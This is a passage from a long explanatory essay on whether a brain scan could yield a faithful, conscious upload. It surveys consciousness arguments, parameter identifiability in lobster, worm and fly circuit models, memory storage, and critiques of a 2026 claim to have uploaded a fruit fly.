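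Such machines are attractive because they save energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023) report in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between a conventional computer's processor and its separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data. A device that calculates where it stores its connection strengths avoids most of this power use, but its owner cannot copy what it has learned.

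Brains seem to be mortal computers in this sense. A synapse's strength changed while it was connected to one particular cell, with its own threshold and mix of ion channels, so a strength of 0.62 may be right only for that cell. Recording all the strengths and then attaching them to average neurons would repeat the mistake of copying the 1.5.

The natural reply is to measure the quirks too, and store the 0.8 beside the 1.5. An ordinary computer can then multiply the two numbers, or an engineer can set the second chip to 1.09 to get the right answer there. In a brain database, the quirks would be extra parameters for each cell, which is roughly what the more detailed levels of the roadmap already include.

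But copying a system in this way may be much harder than training it. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton says that the learning algorithm must exploit the hardware's analog properties without having a good model of them. Copying the result requires such a model. If a connection's flaw also depends on its temperature, its age and the activity of its neighbours, one stored number won't describe it, and the copier will need an equation for every connection.

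According to Kleiner, "mortal computation" can mean an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. In that case, measuring the quirks would solve the problem in principle. The term can also mean a kind of computation that no conventional computer performs. Kleiner tries to show that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one.

Every program is built out of a processor's basic instructions. Kleiner infers that any system that can carry out a program's computation can also carry out those instructions. Some conscious animals presumably can't, since nobody can program them. So if all conscious creatures share a computation, that computation isn't a program.

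This argument leaves open whether an emulation could work. By the same reasoning, the computation of two physical units wired like the memory in the opening section wouldn't be a program, because they also couldn't run a processor's instructions. Yet two lines of source code reproduce everything they do, step by step. Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the result it calculates, and concedes that an immortal computation might still be able to realise a mortal one.

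Recent work on "biological computation" tries to identify what ordinary computers lack. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories relevant to AI consciousness, Milinkovic and Aru argue that processes at every scale of the brain are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They also argue that the brain mixes continuous and discrete processes, and that its need for energy shapes how it computes. They don't require carbon, so a machine made of something else might qualify if it computed in the same way.

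SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) applies the noise reply to the continuous processes, noting that people happily listen to digital copies of analog recordings. Tight coupling is a more serious difficulty, but it isn't the same as a lack of scale separation. For example, alcohol acts on molecules and changes how a whole person thinks, yet a model might predict its effects from its concentration in each part of the brain, without tracking every molecule.

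If the second claim is right, a person's files would be useless on any machine that didn't share her brain's physical peculiarities, even if they recorded every setting of her brain correctly. A stronger version of the claim would require a new kind of computer, but the files could still be copied between such computers if engineers could make the computers similar enough.

### A perfect copy that feels nothing

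Even if engineers solved these problems and built a program that behaved exactly as a particular woman would, it might have no experiences. The philosopher Mandelbaum reaches this possibility in *Everything and More* (2022) through a dilemma for people who expect the connectome to be enough. A connectome omits neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which can switch whole circuits on or off. Even in the roundworm, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

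Supporters of uploading could respond that the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below, which would mean recording much more data. Otherwise, Mandelbaum thinks, they may have to accept the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience requires the specific machinery of a brain. If that theory is right, no upload running on an ordinary computer would be conscious.

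Neuromodulators are a good argument against a file that contains only wiring, but they do little to support the biological theory, because a database can also describe chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom already think an emulation would very likely need neuromodulators that nobody has discovered yet. They expect this to be only a minor problem, because the undiscovered neuromodulators should resemble the known ones.

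Mandelbaum also presents an argument for the biological theory from the philosopher Ned Block. In a well-known experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters but have access to only a few of them. If he is right, experience is more than information that the rest of the mind can use, contrary to one leading functional theory.

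But the cue works only because the brain briefly keeps information about every row. That brief store also has a function, and a program could include it. So even if Block is right about the letters, some other functional theory might be true. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

He also suggests that uploads without experience might lack desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. They would have no reason to do anything and would just be "giant calculators". This might happen to an upload made from a connectome alone. It couldn't happen to a perfect functional copy, which by definition would get up and make coffee whenever the original would. If the copy sat still instead, people would notice that it had failed to reproduce her behaviour.

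In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a position called biological naturalism. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present path, but that artificial consciousness is more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. One of his reasons, as summarised in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

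That reason only implies that more data is needed. Biological naturalism also requires the claim that a simulated metabolism isn't enough. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but says this difference alone doesn't make biology necessary. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

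*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives a possible reason for the further step. It argues that physical processes alone produce consciousness, and that calling them a computation only describes them. The same is true of a pocket calculator, in which electric currents produce the answer. But a mechanical calculator that fits the same description adds just as well, so the argument doesn't settle whether a different physical process could produce experience.

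If the third claim is right, the woman's files could completely describe her behaviour and still not be a mind. The running program would output complaints of a toothache and requests for a dentist, but it wouldn't be in pain. Adding data wouldn't change this, because the description would already be complete.

### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The best-known reply to the third claim is a thought experiment in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014). A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and then replaces it. More devices replace neurons until none are left, and by then a computer may be doing all the processing. At every stage the remaining parts receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as she would have without the replacements, and if she said she was conscious at the start, she will still say so at the end.

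Her experience must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished when engineers replaced one part, they could instead replace that part in ten smaller pieces, then divide those pieces again. Either the loss would turn out to be gradual, or all her experience would depend on one tiny component, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

If her experience faded, at some stage she would still be conscious but, for example, see only in black and white. She would still praise the colours of a sunset and apparently believe what she said. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so badly wrong about her own experience while her mind otherwise worked normally. He concludes that her experience would most likely remain throughout, and therefore that a complete upload would be conscious too.

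This argument assumes that the devices can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, so it doesn't answer the first two claims. Chalmers says the argument would fail if a neuron's behaviour couldn't be computed. The devices might also have to do more than pass on electrical signals. If a neuron's use of energy and release of chemicals affect its neighbours, a device has to reproduce those effects too, and it might end up rather like a living cell.

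Someone who accepts the biological theory can also say that experience would fade. What the woman says and believes about the sunset would depend on how her brain was organised, and the replacements are designed to preserve that organisation. She would therefore praise the colours whether or not she saw them, so we can't tell from her words whether her experience has faded. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for the replacements to turn everybody into unfeeling zombies, but he expects few people would take this seriously once their friends and relatives had partly artificial brains.

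No measurement can currently settle the disagreement. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that we lack a theory of consciousness good enough for us to trust any measurement of it. Even a theory that worked for human brains might not apply to machines.

Chalmers compares consciousness with properties that a simulation preserves and properties that it doesn't. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts are organised. If the replacement argument works, experience also depends only on organisation, and a good enough emulation would have it. If Seth is right, experience may be more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't reproduce.

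Even a conscious upload might not be the same person who was scanned. Chalmers notes that a perfect twin of his would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but would still be a different person, and killing Chalmers would still do harm even if the twin survived. He is unsure whether someone whose brain was destroyed in the scan would live on as the upload, and says he would hesitate before trying it.

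## Whether a scan of a brain fixes how it behaves

To build an upload that behaves like the person, supporters of the database proposal would take the parameters from a scan, which shows the brain's structure but not its activity. Supporters of learned weights would take them from recordings of the brain's activity or the person's behavior. Both plans depend on whether the measurements leave only one possible set of parameters, a property called identifiability.

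The two-unit memory from the opening section shows that devices with identical scans can behave differently. Suppose the scan reveals all four connections and their strengths but neither threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the pair works as before. If they are 2, the pair still stores which unit was on, but an input of 3 no longer switches it, because unit 2 receives only 3 − 2 = 1. If they are 3, a unit can't keep itself on, so the pair loses what it stored at the next step.

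Some gaps are harmless, though. If every input to this system is a whole number, every sum is too, so a threshold of 0.4 has the same effect as a threshold of 1. A copy with the wrong threshold would behave correctly until it received an input of 0.5. Judging a copy therefore requires knowing which parameters its makers had to guess and what inputs it will receive, as well as how many parameters they guessed.

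### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers usually store a connectome as a matrix whose entries count the synapses from one neuron to another. According to Mineault, such a matrix omits the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, and the electrical properties of each neuron, which depend on dozens of kinds of ion channel. The fly model described earlier filled these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and tuning one constant.

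Even whether a connection excites or inhibits can be unclear. Some cells in the retina release both GABA, which usually inhibits, and acetylcholine, which often excites. In the worm, a neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it because AFD also releases a neuropeptide. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They also point out that neuromodulators and plasticity can make the same wiring work as different circuits.

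Plasticity rules are particularly hard to infer from a scan because they describe how synapses change, and a scan captures only one moment. Two synapses that look identical in a scan could respond differently to the same experience.

Much of this information is missing because most existing connectomes were made with electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells but very little about their molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an alternative, expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses and keeps molecular labels in place. A future scan could therefore contain much more than wiring, so evidence that wiring alone is insufficient doesn't show that every scan would be insufficient. For now, a simulation built from a connectome is "a twin of the wiring" run under assumed dynamics, according to the 2026 review *Connectomes*.

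### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known evidence on identifiability comes from the stomach of a lobster. A small cluster of neurons there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order, over and over. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits is

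(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of the circuits, and the cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of them, or 20%. They then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters to set a normal range for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst. All 15 features were in range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

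These successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues also selected 633 circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature from one medium-speed example, and most synapses in this group still varied over the full range. A more recent modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found a similar result with closely matched rhythms, where seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the values allowed.

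This makes it harder to work out a circuit's parameters by recording its normal activity. The implications for scanning the circuit are mixed. A copy apparently doesn't need exactly the original's values, but almost 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, and Prinz and colleagues conclude that the values have to balance one another. A modeller who filled the gaps with averages from many lobsters might produce a combination that no lobster has and that doesn't work.

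Some of the simulated circuits had identical synapses but produced very different rhythms because their neurons differed. So even a perfect measurement of every synapse wouldn't have been enough to predict the rhythm. A follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, used 100 models with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels, which a wiring map leaves out.

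Circuits that match under normal conditions may also behave differently under unusual ones. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one cell of a rhythmic network, which shifts the rhythm's timing and can reveal the strengths of individual connections. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring their circuits to work under various neuromodulators might rule out many more of them.

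Three simplified neurons are far simpler than a brain, and a steady rhythm is easy to reproduce. But the circuit shows why modellers shouldn't stop at the first model that fits. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a better approach, which estimates the whole range of parameter sets compatible with the data. The paper applies it to 31 parameters in a crab's version of this circuit. Modellers can then at least see how much the data leave uncertain.

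### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

*C. elegans* has had a published wiring diagram, or connectome, since 1986, longer than any other animal. Randi and colleagues compared this wiring with the signals that pass between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and showed their activity through fluorescence, then stimulated neurons in the head one at a time and watched the rest. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the tested pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

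The wiring was a poor guide to these pairs. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than distant ones, but a large share of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response. Since a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, Randi and colleagues built a model that included every path, using connection strengths from the wiring and signs estimated from gene expression. On the R² measure, where 1 means perfect predictions, the model scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response every time.

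The strengths and signs of the connections might have been wrong, so the researchers fitted both to the measurements without adding any connections. The predictions improved but were still poor. Under the model's assumptions, then, no choice of strengths for the known connections would reproduce the signals.

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, three of the strongest responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often as fast as other pairs.

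The engineered worms were unhealthy, crawling at about a seventh of normal speed even before the researchers immobilised them, and their signals may have been abnormal too. The model's assumptions about timing could also explain some of the mismatch. Neuropeptides may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to drift. A database could also include neuropeptide connections. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene expression to map the worm's likely connections through monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and some of its neuropeptide connections.

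Forty years after that first diagram, worm models still cover only parts of the animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models with a simulated body can reproduce specific behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) simulates a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) sorts the worm's neurons into groups that synchronise in simulation. These groups differ from those other researchers have found in the signal atlas, although the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a direct comparison. The paper acknowledges that its simulations leave out signalling outside synapses.

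### Koene's case for measuring what each part does

Randi and colleagues also built a model from the measured signals instead of the anatomy. For each connected pair, they found a function, called a kernel, that converts the activity of the first neuron into the response of the second. The model made of these kernels predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than any of the wiring-based models did.

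Koene thinks emulation mostly consists of this sort of work. A kernel is the first sum in the Volterra series used for Berger's prosthesis, and the researchers obtained it by treating everything between two neurons as a black box. They didn't measure the second sum, which covers pairs of inputs, and they say future experiments should stimulate several neurons at once.

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Koene says that builders of an emulation will probably need both a connectome and a great deal of electrical recording. He thinks they are less likely to need a map of every protein in a brain. They could study proteins thoroughly in representative samples and learn how scan measurements relate to the values a model needs. Software would then use a library of these relationships to choose plausible values for parts of a brain that nobody has recorded.

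Koene also lists an experiment to test the approach, in which researchers would divide a piece of tissue such as the retina into small subsystems, work out what each does, and check whether the reassembled model behaves like the whole. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some reason for optimism. It predicts from the fly's wiring that activity will divide into small groups of neurons with little effect on one another. If so, researchers could study the groups separately. But the worm shows why they should check this prediction by stimulating real neurons.

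Koene considers the worm a strange test case. He says its 302 neurons don't spike and are so different from one another that they are more like 302 brain regions. He would prefer the fruit fly, which has many near-identical copies of the same types of cell. That repetition helps a lot with identifiability.

### Fly wiring trained on a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined a connectome with the training methods used for artificial networks. They modelled 64 types of cell that help a fly detect motion, with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. They took the connections from electron microscopy and kept them fixed. Cells of the same type shared a resting voltage and time constant, and all connections between the same two types shared one value for the strength of a single synapse.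 That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown too.

They then trained the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in video clips. Training could adjust the 734 numbers and a small decoder that read the answer from the model's cells, but it used no recordings from flies. Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the model's cells with measurements from 26 published studies. Experiments had established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten best networks, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. The networks also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors.

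Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted responses to light and dark mostly correctly, but they were poor at predicting which direction of movement a motion detector responds to most strongly. Networks trained on the task but given only which types of cell connect did poorly on both.

Even with both constraints, some ambiguity remained. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks, and a motion detector called T4c came out in three different forms:

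| What T4c responds to in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

Networks with a backwards T4c had an average error on the task only 0.4% higher than networks with a correct one. In the backwards networks, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. So a researcher who recorded only T4c could discard the wrong networks and infer how the other two types behave without recording them.

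Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, turned this idea into a general theory. They trained one artificial network, the student, to reproduce the activity of another, the teacher, which stood for a brain. The two networks had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring and a shared task were often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. According to an abstract of the work on the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can also indicate which neurons are most useful to record.

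The two-unit memory shows how recording one cell can reveal something about another. Suppose somebody knows that unit 1 has a threshold of 1 but doesn't know unit 2's threshold, and can watch only unit 1. They start the pair at (1,0) and give unit 2 an input of 3 for two steps. If unit 1 turns off, unit 2 must have turned on and inhibited it, so unit 2's threshold can't be more than 1.

This is encouraging for emulating large brains, because nobody expects to record every neuron in one. But the student had the right kind of equations from the start, and the worm study suggests that real brains contain interactions that modellers haven't included in their models. A few recordings can help modellers choose among candidate models, but they can't add a mechanism that all the candidates lack.

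Sparse wiring may also make a brain's activity easier to predict from a scan. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recreate their activity from the wiring and the task alone. The correlation with the original activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density. By the roadmap's round figures, a human neuron connects to about one in ten million others, which is far sparser than 10%.

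The harder problem for an upload is that training needs a task. Every fly must detect motion, and people can define that task precisely enough to train a network on it. There is no equivalent task for a memory such as being bitten by a dog at age four. A network with human wiring might learn to see and walk by practising, but practice wouldn't recover a particular memory unless the wiring or synapses already contained it.

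### Whether a synapse's size gives its strength

If a memory is stored in the strengths of synapses, a scan has to measure those strengths, and counting synapses may not be enough. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* describes recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex. One cell's effect on the other varied twentyfold but was only weakly related to the number of synapses between them. The experimenters attributed most of the variation to differences in how likely each synapse was to release its transmitter.

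Synapse size seems more informative. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, reports that larger synapses tend to produce larger currents and are more likely to release transmitter. Microscopes can measure size, so a scan could capture at least some of the variation that counting misses. But the relationship is approximate. The receiving side of a synapse contains more than a thousand kinds of protein, according to *Calcium signaling and postsynaptic density dynamics*, and synapses may differ in strength if these proteins are arranged differently.

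Approximate strengths might still preserve a memory if it is spread over enough synapses. Suppose learning something strengthened 100 synapses by one unit each, and each estimate from the scan is wrong by about one unit in a random direction. The total effect of the learning is 100 units, while the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about √100 = 10. If the same memory depended on four synapses, the effect would be 4 and the typical error 2, so the copy might well lose it. Errors in the same direction wouldn't cancel, which could be a problem if researchers relied on measurements from mice.

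The review also notes that synapses grow and shrink by themselves, which makes them seem poorly suited to storing memories for decades. Some theories therefore place memories in the pattern of connections across a network, while others place them inside the cell.

### Whether memories are in the structure at all

There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that people keep their memories after operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, even though this can stop the brain's electrical activity for a long time. So an upload's files would probably need to record only whatever lets a brain restart with its memories intact, not the voltages at the moment of death.

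Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories are mainly lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. When asked whether a specific memory could in principle be read from a static map of a whole brain, even one that included its individual molecules, 46% agreed and 32% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that a brain preserved with current chemical methods would keep enough information to decode some memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for a successful emulation was also about 40%.

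Fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part, and those interested in brain preservation may have been more likely to reply. The survey is still useful evidence that the matter isn't settled. Respondents' median estimates for the first emulations were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

The minority view is that synapses store only part of a memory, or merely provide access to it. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but say the field still lacks conclusive proof. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe a finding that the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit can disappear when neurons are chilled, then reappear in the same places when they are warmed. Something other than the bumps must therefore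 record where they belong. Candidates inside the cell include chemical marks on DNA and changes to proteins and ion channels. Smythies (2015) reviews three more speculative proposals in *Off the beaten track*, an opinion paper meant to introduce the ideas rather than test them.

If the minority is right, the database would need more information about each cell, but the amount might be manageable. Storing one byte for the activity of each of 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons would take about 1,720 terabytes, similar to the earlier estimate for the list of connections. The difficulty would be collecting this information, since an electron microscope shows almost none of it.

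### A file that is part measured and part fitted

Put together, this evidence suggests a division of labour between scanning and fitting:

| Part of the file | What a good scan could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Nearly all of them | Corrections to tracing errors |
| Excitation or inhibition | A good guess from molecular labels | Cells that release several signals |
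| Synaptic strength | An estimate from size and number | The scale, and much of the individual variation |
| Delays | An estimate from the length and thickness of axons | Exact timing |
| Ion channels and thresholds | The cell's type, and perhaps its channels | How the cell actually fires |
| Neuromodulators | Which cells release and detect them | How far they spread and what they change |
| Plasticity rules | Very little | The rules, from experiments on living tissue |

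Nobody could fill in the last column for a human brain by recording the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future, so they call for methods that infer what a cell does from its structure and molecules. Researchers would develop these methods on animals whose brains they had both recorded and scanned, then apply them to a person's brain scan.

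The database and weights proposals would both learn how structure relates to function in some brains, then use that relationship to infer function from structure in another. Koene's library would predict how a cell behaves from its appearance, and the hypernetwork in lo-fi uploading would predict a network's weights from a brain scan. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model already combines the two approaches, with more than a million measured connections and 734 trained numbers.

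A mixed file could still be closer to a readable map or to the weights of an ordinary neural network. In the fly model, every trained number stands for something physical, such as the resting voltage of a type of cell. A less cautious builder might replace a whole region with an ordinary neural network, whose weights wouldn't stand for anything physical. But physical labels don't guarantee correct values, since the networks whose T4c cells preferred the wrong direction of motion had the same labels as the others.

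Combining a person's scan with data from donors works best for what people have in common. If all cells of some type fire in much the same way, researchers can learn how they fire from donors and apply that to everyone, but a person's memories can't come from donors. When software fills in a synapse's strength from a library, it picks a value typical for a synapse of that size, so whatever made that synapse unusual is lost unless the scan recorded it in some other way.

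## How to tell a faithful copy from a convincing one

If builders have to estimate some of the values in an upload's files, they need a way to check whether the finished model is a good copy. The obvious test is to give the model a body and watch what it does. In 2026 several people did this with models of the fruit fly's brain, and the videos made the models look much more accurate than they were.

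In early March, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. A display beside it shows neurons lighting up. Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to Gizmodo. On 8 March the company's chief executive announced the fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and said it had "91% behavior accuracy".

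This seems to be the 91% from Shiu and colleagues' paper. They tested a brain model without a body, so the figure doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

### How Eon's fly works

Two days later the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), which is much more careful. The team had joined existing models of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Brain and body take turns in a loop:

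1. An event in the virtual world makes certain sensory neurons fire. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu and colleagues' brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. With the model's delay of 1.8 milliseconds per synapse, a signal can cross at most eight synapses in that time.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 triggers antennal grooming, and MN9, the proboscis neuron described earlier, triggers feeding.
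4. Controllers in the body turn these commands into movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Only some of this came from the scan of a fly's brain:

| Part of the demonstration | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Software's estimate from the microscope images |
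| How strongly an event drives the sensory neurons | Eon's choice, by hand |
| Which output neurons matter, and how much each affects the body | Eon's choice, guided by published experiments |
| How the legs move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Visual activity | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the visual system |

Eon feeds the predicted visual activity into the brain model but describes it as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The fly finds the banana using invisible taste cues.

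Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating its engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows how little the brain model has to do. The model can trigger a left turn without computing where any of the six legs should go. In a real fly, much of that computation happens in the nerve cord, which Eon's model leaves out.

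Eon acknowledges many other limits in its technical account. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon uses only a handful. The model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. Its neurons that detect an approaching threat can activate escape neurons, but the team hasn't connected these to the body. Eon also warns that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

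These limits are hard to reconcile with calling the fly "uploaded". Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### What the brain model adds

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected to the announcement in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, mainly because the body can hide the brain model's mistakes. A controller that can already balance and step can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a clean step, so good walking tells a viewer little about the signal.

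The foundation also thinks the virtual world may be too easy. The fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment, such as grooming when dusty or eating when there is food, so it is hard to tell whether the brain model is selecting the fly's behavior. The display of neurons is misleading because it shows activity from the visual model, while Shiu and colleagues' model steers the fly.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He said it was unclear whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one, because the company hadn't published the details. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted in March that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new part that connects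 it to the body.

Turaga is probably right about the walking, since the controller supplies the steps, but the connectome does contribute the link from sugar to feeding. Eon's fly feeds when MN9 fires, and sugar hardly ever activated MN9 once Shiu and colleagues had shuffled their model's connection strengths, so a shuffled version of the fly would rarely eat. However, a programmer could supply the same link with one line of code telling the body to feed when it touches sugar, and the video would look much the same.

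### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had been working since December to show how misleading such models can be. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, her team posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026), in which a roundworm's connectome controls a fly's body.

The brain model has the worm's 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses and its sign on the sending neuron's transmitter, much as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly. The virtual body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles change. The team mixed these signals at random and sent the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They did not train this step or take into account whether a given neuron normally detects touch or chemicals.

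The team added an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The network compresses the activity into 16 numbers before computing the forces. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tried many movements and adjusted the network's weights to favor those that matched the recorded leg movements of real flies. The worm's own connections stayed fixed during training.

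The chimera walked very well. Its joint angles and leg coordination closely resembled those of real flies, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. They argue that the trained output network did all the learning and that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's.

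The team didn't test a random network, which is the biggest gap in the paper. The journal eLife published it with three reviews. The first reviewer supported the challenge to Eon's claims but thought the counterexample lacked rigour too, and asked the team to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and a simpler system that changes over time.

The second and third reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The third suspected that the trick would be harder with non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. That reviewer also asked how the researchers would have recognised a meaningless model if it had contained a fly's brain with the senses connected correctly.

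*The digital sphinx* shows that researchers can get realistic walking from a connectome that has nothing to do with walking. It doesn't show how Eon's fly works, because its model isn't a replica of that fly. Eon hadn't published its method, so Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task and training, and Eon says it set the links between its fly's brain and body by hand.

### Why good walking says little about the wiring

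A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let θ be how far the fly is through a step, from 0° to 360°, and suppose that one leg joint needs a force of cos(θ − 60°), which peaks a sixth of the way through. The brain model has two output neurons, and feedback from the moving legs makes their activity rise and fall once per step. In wiring A, the activities are

neuron 1 = cos θ, neuron 2 = sin θ

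and in wiring B they are

neuron 1 = cos θ, neuron 2 = cos(θ − 30°)

To get the right force, training only has to find two weights for each wiring:

A: 0.50 cos θ + 0.87 sin θ ≈ cos(θ − 60°)

B: −1.00 cos θ + 1.73 cos(θ − 30°) ≈ cos(θ − 60°)

The leg now moves the same way with either wiring. The other legs need different timing, but each needs only its own pair of weights. Almost any wiring works, as long as the two neurons don't peak at the same time or exactly half a step apart. The worm's network has many more than two neurons, and the trained network can do much more than add two numbers, so the trained network's task may well have been easier.

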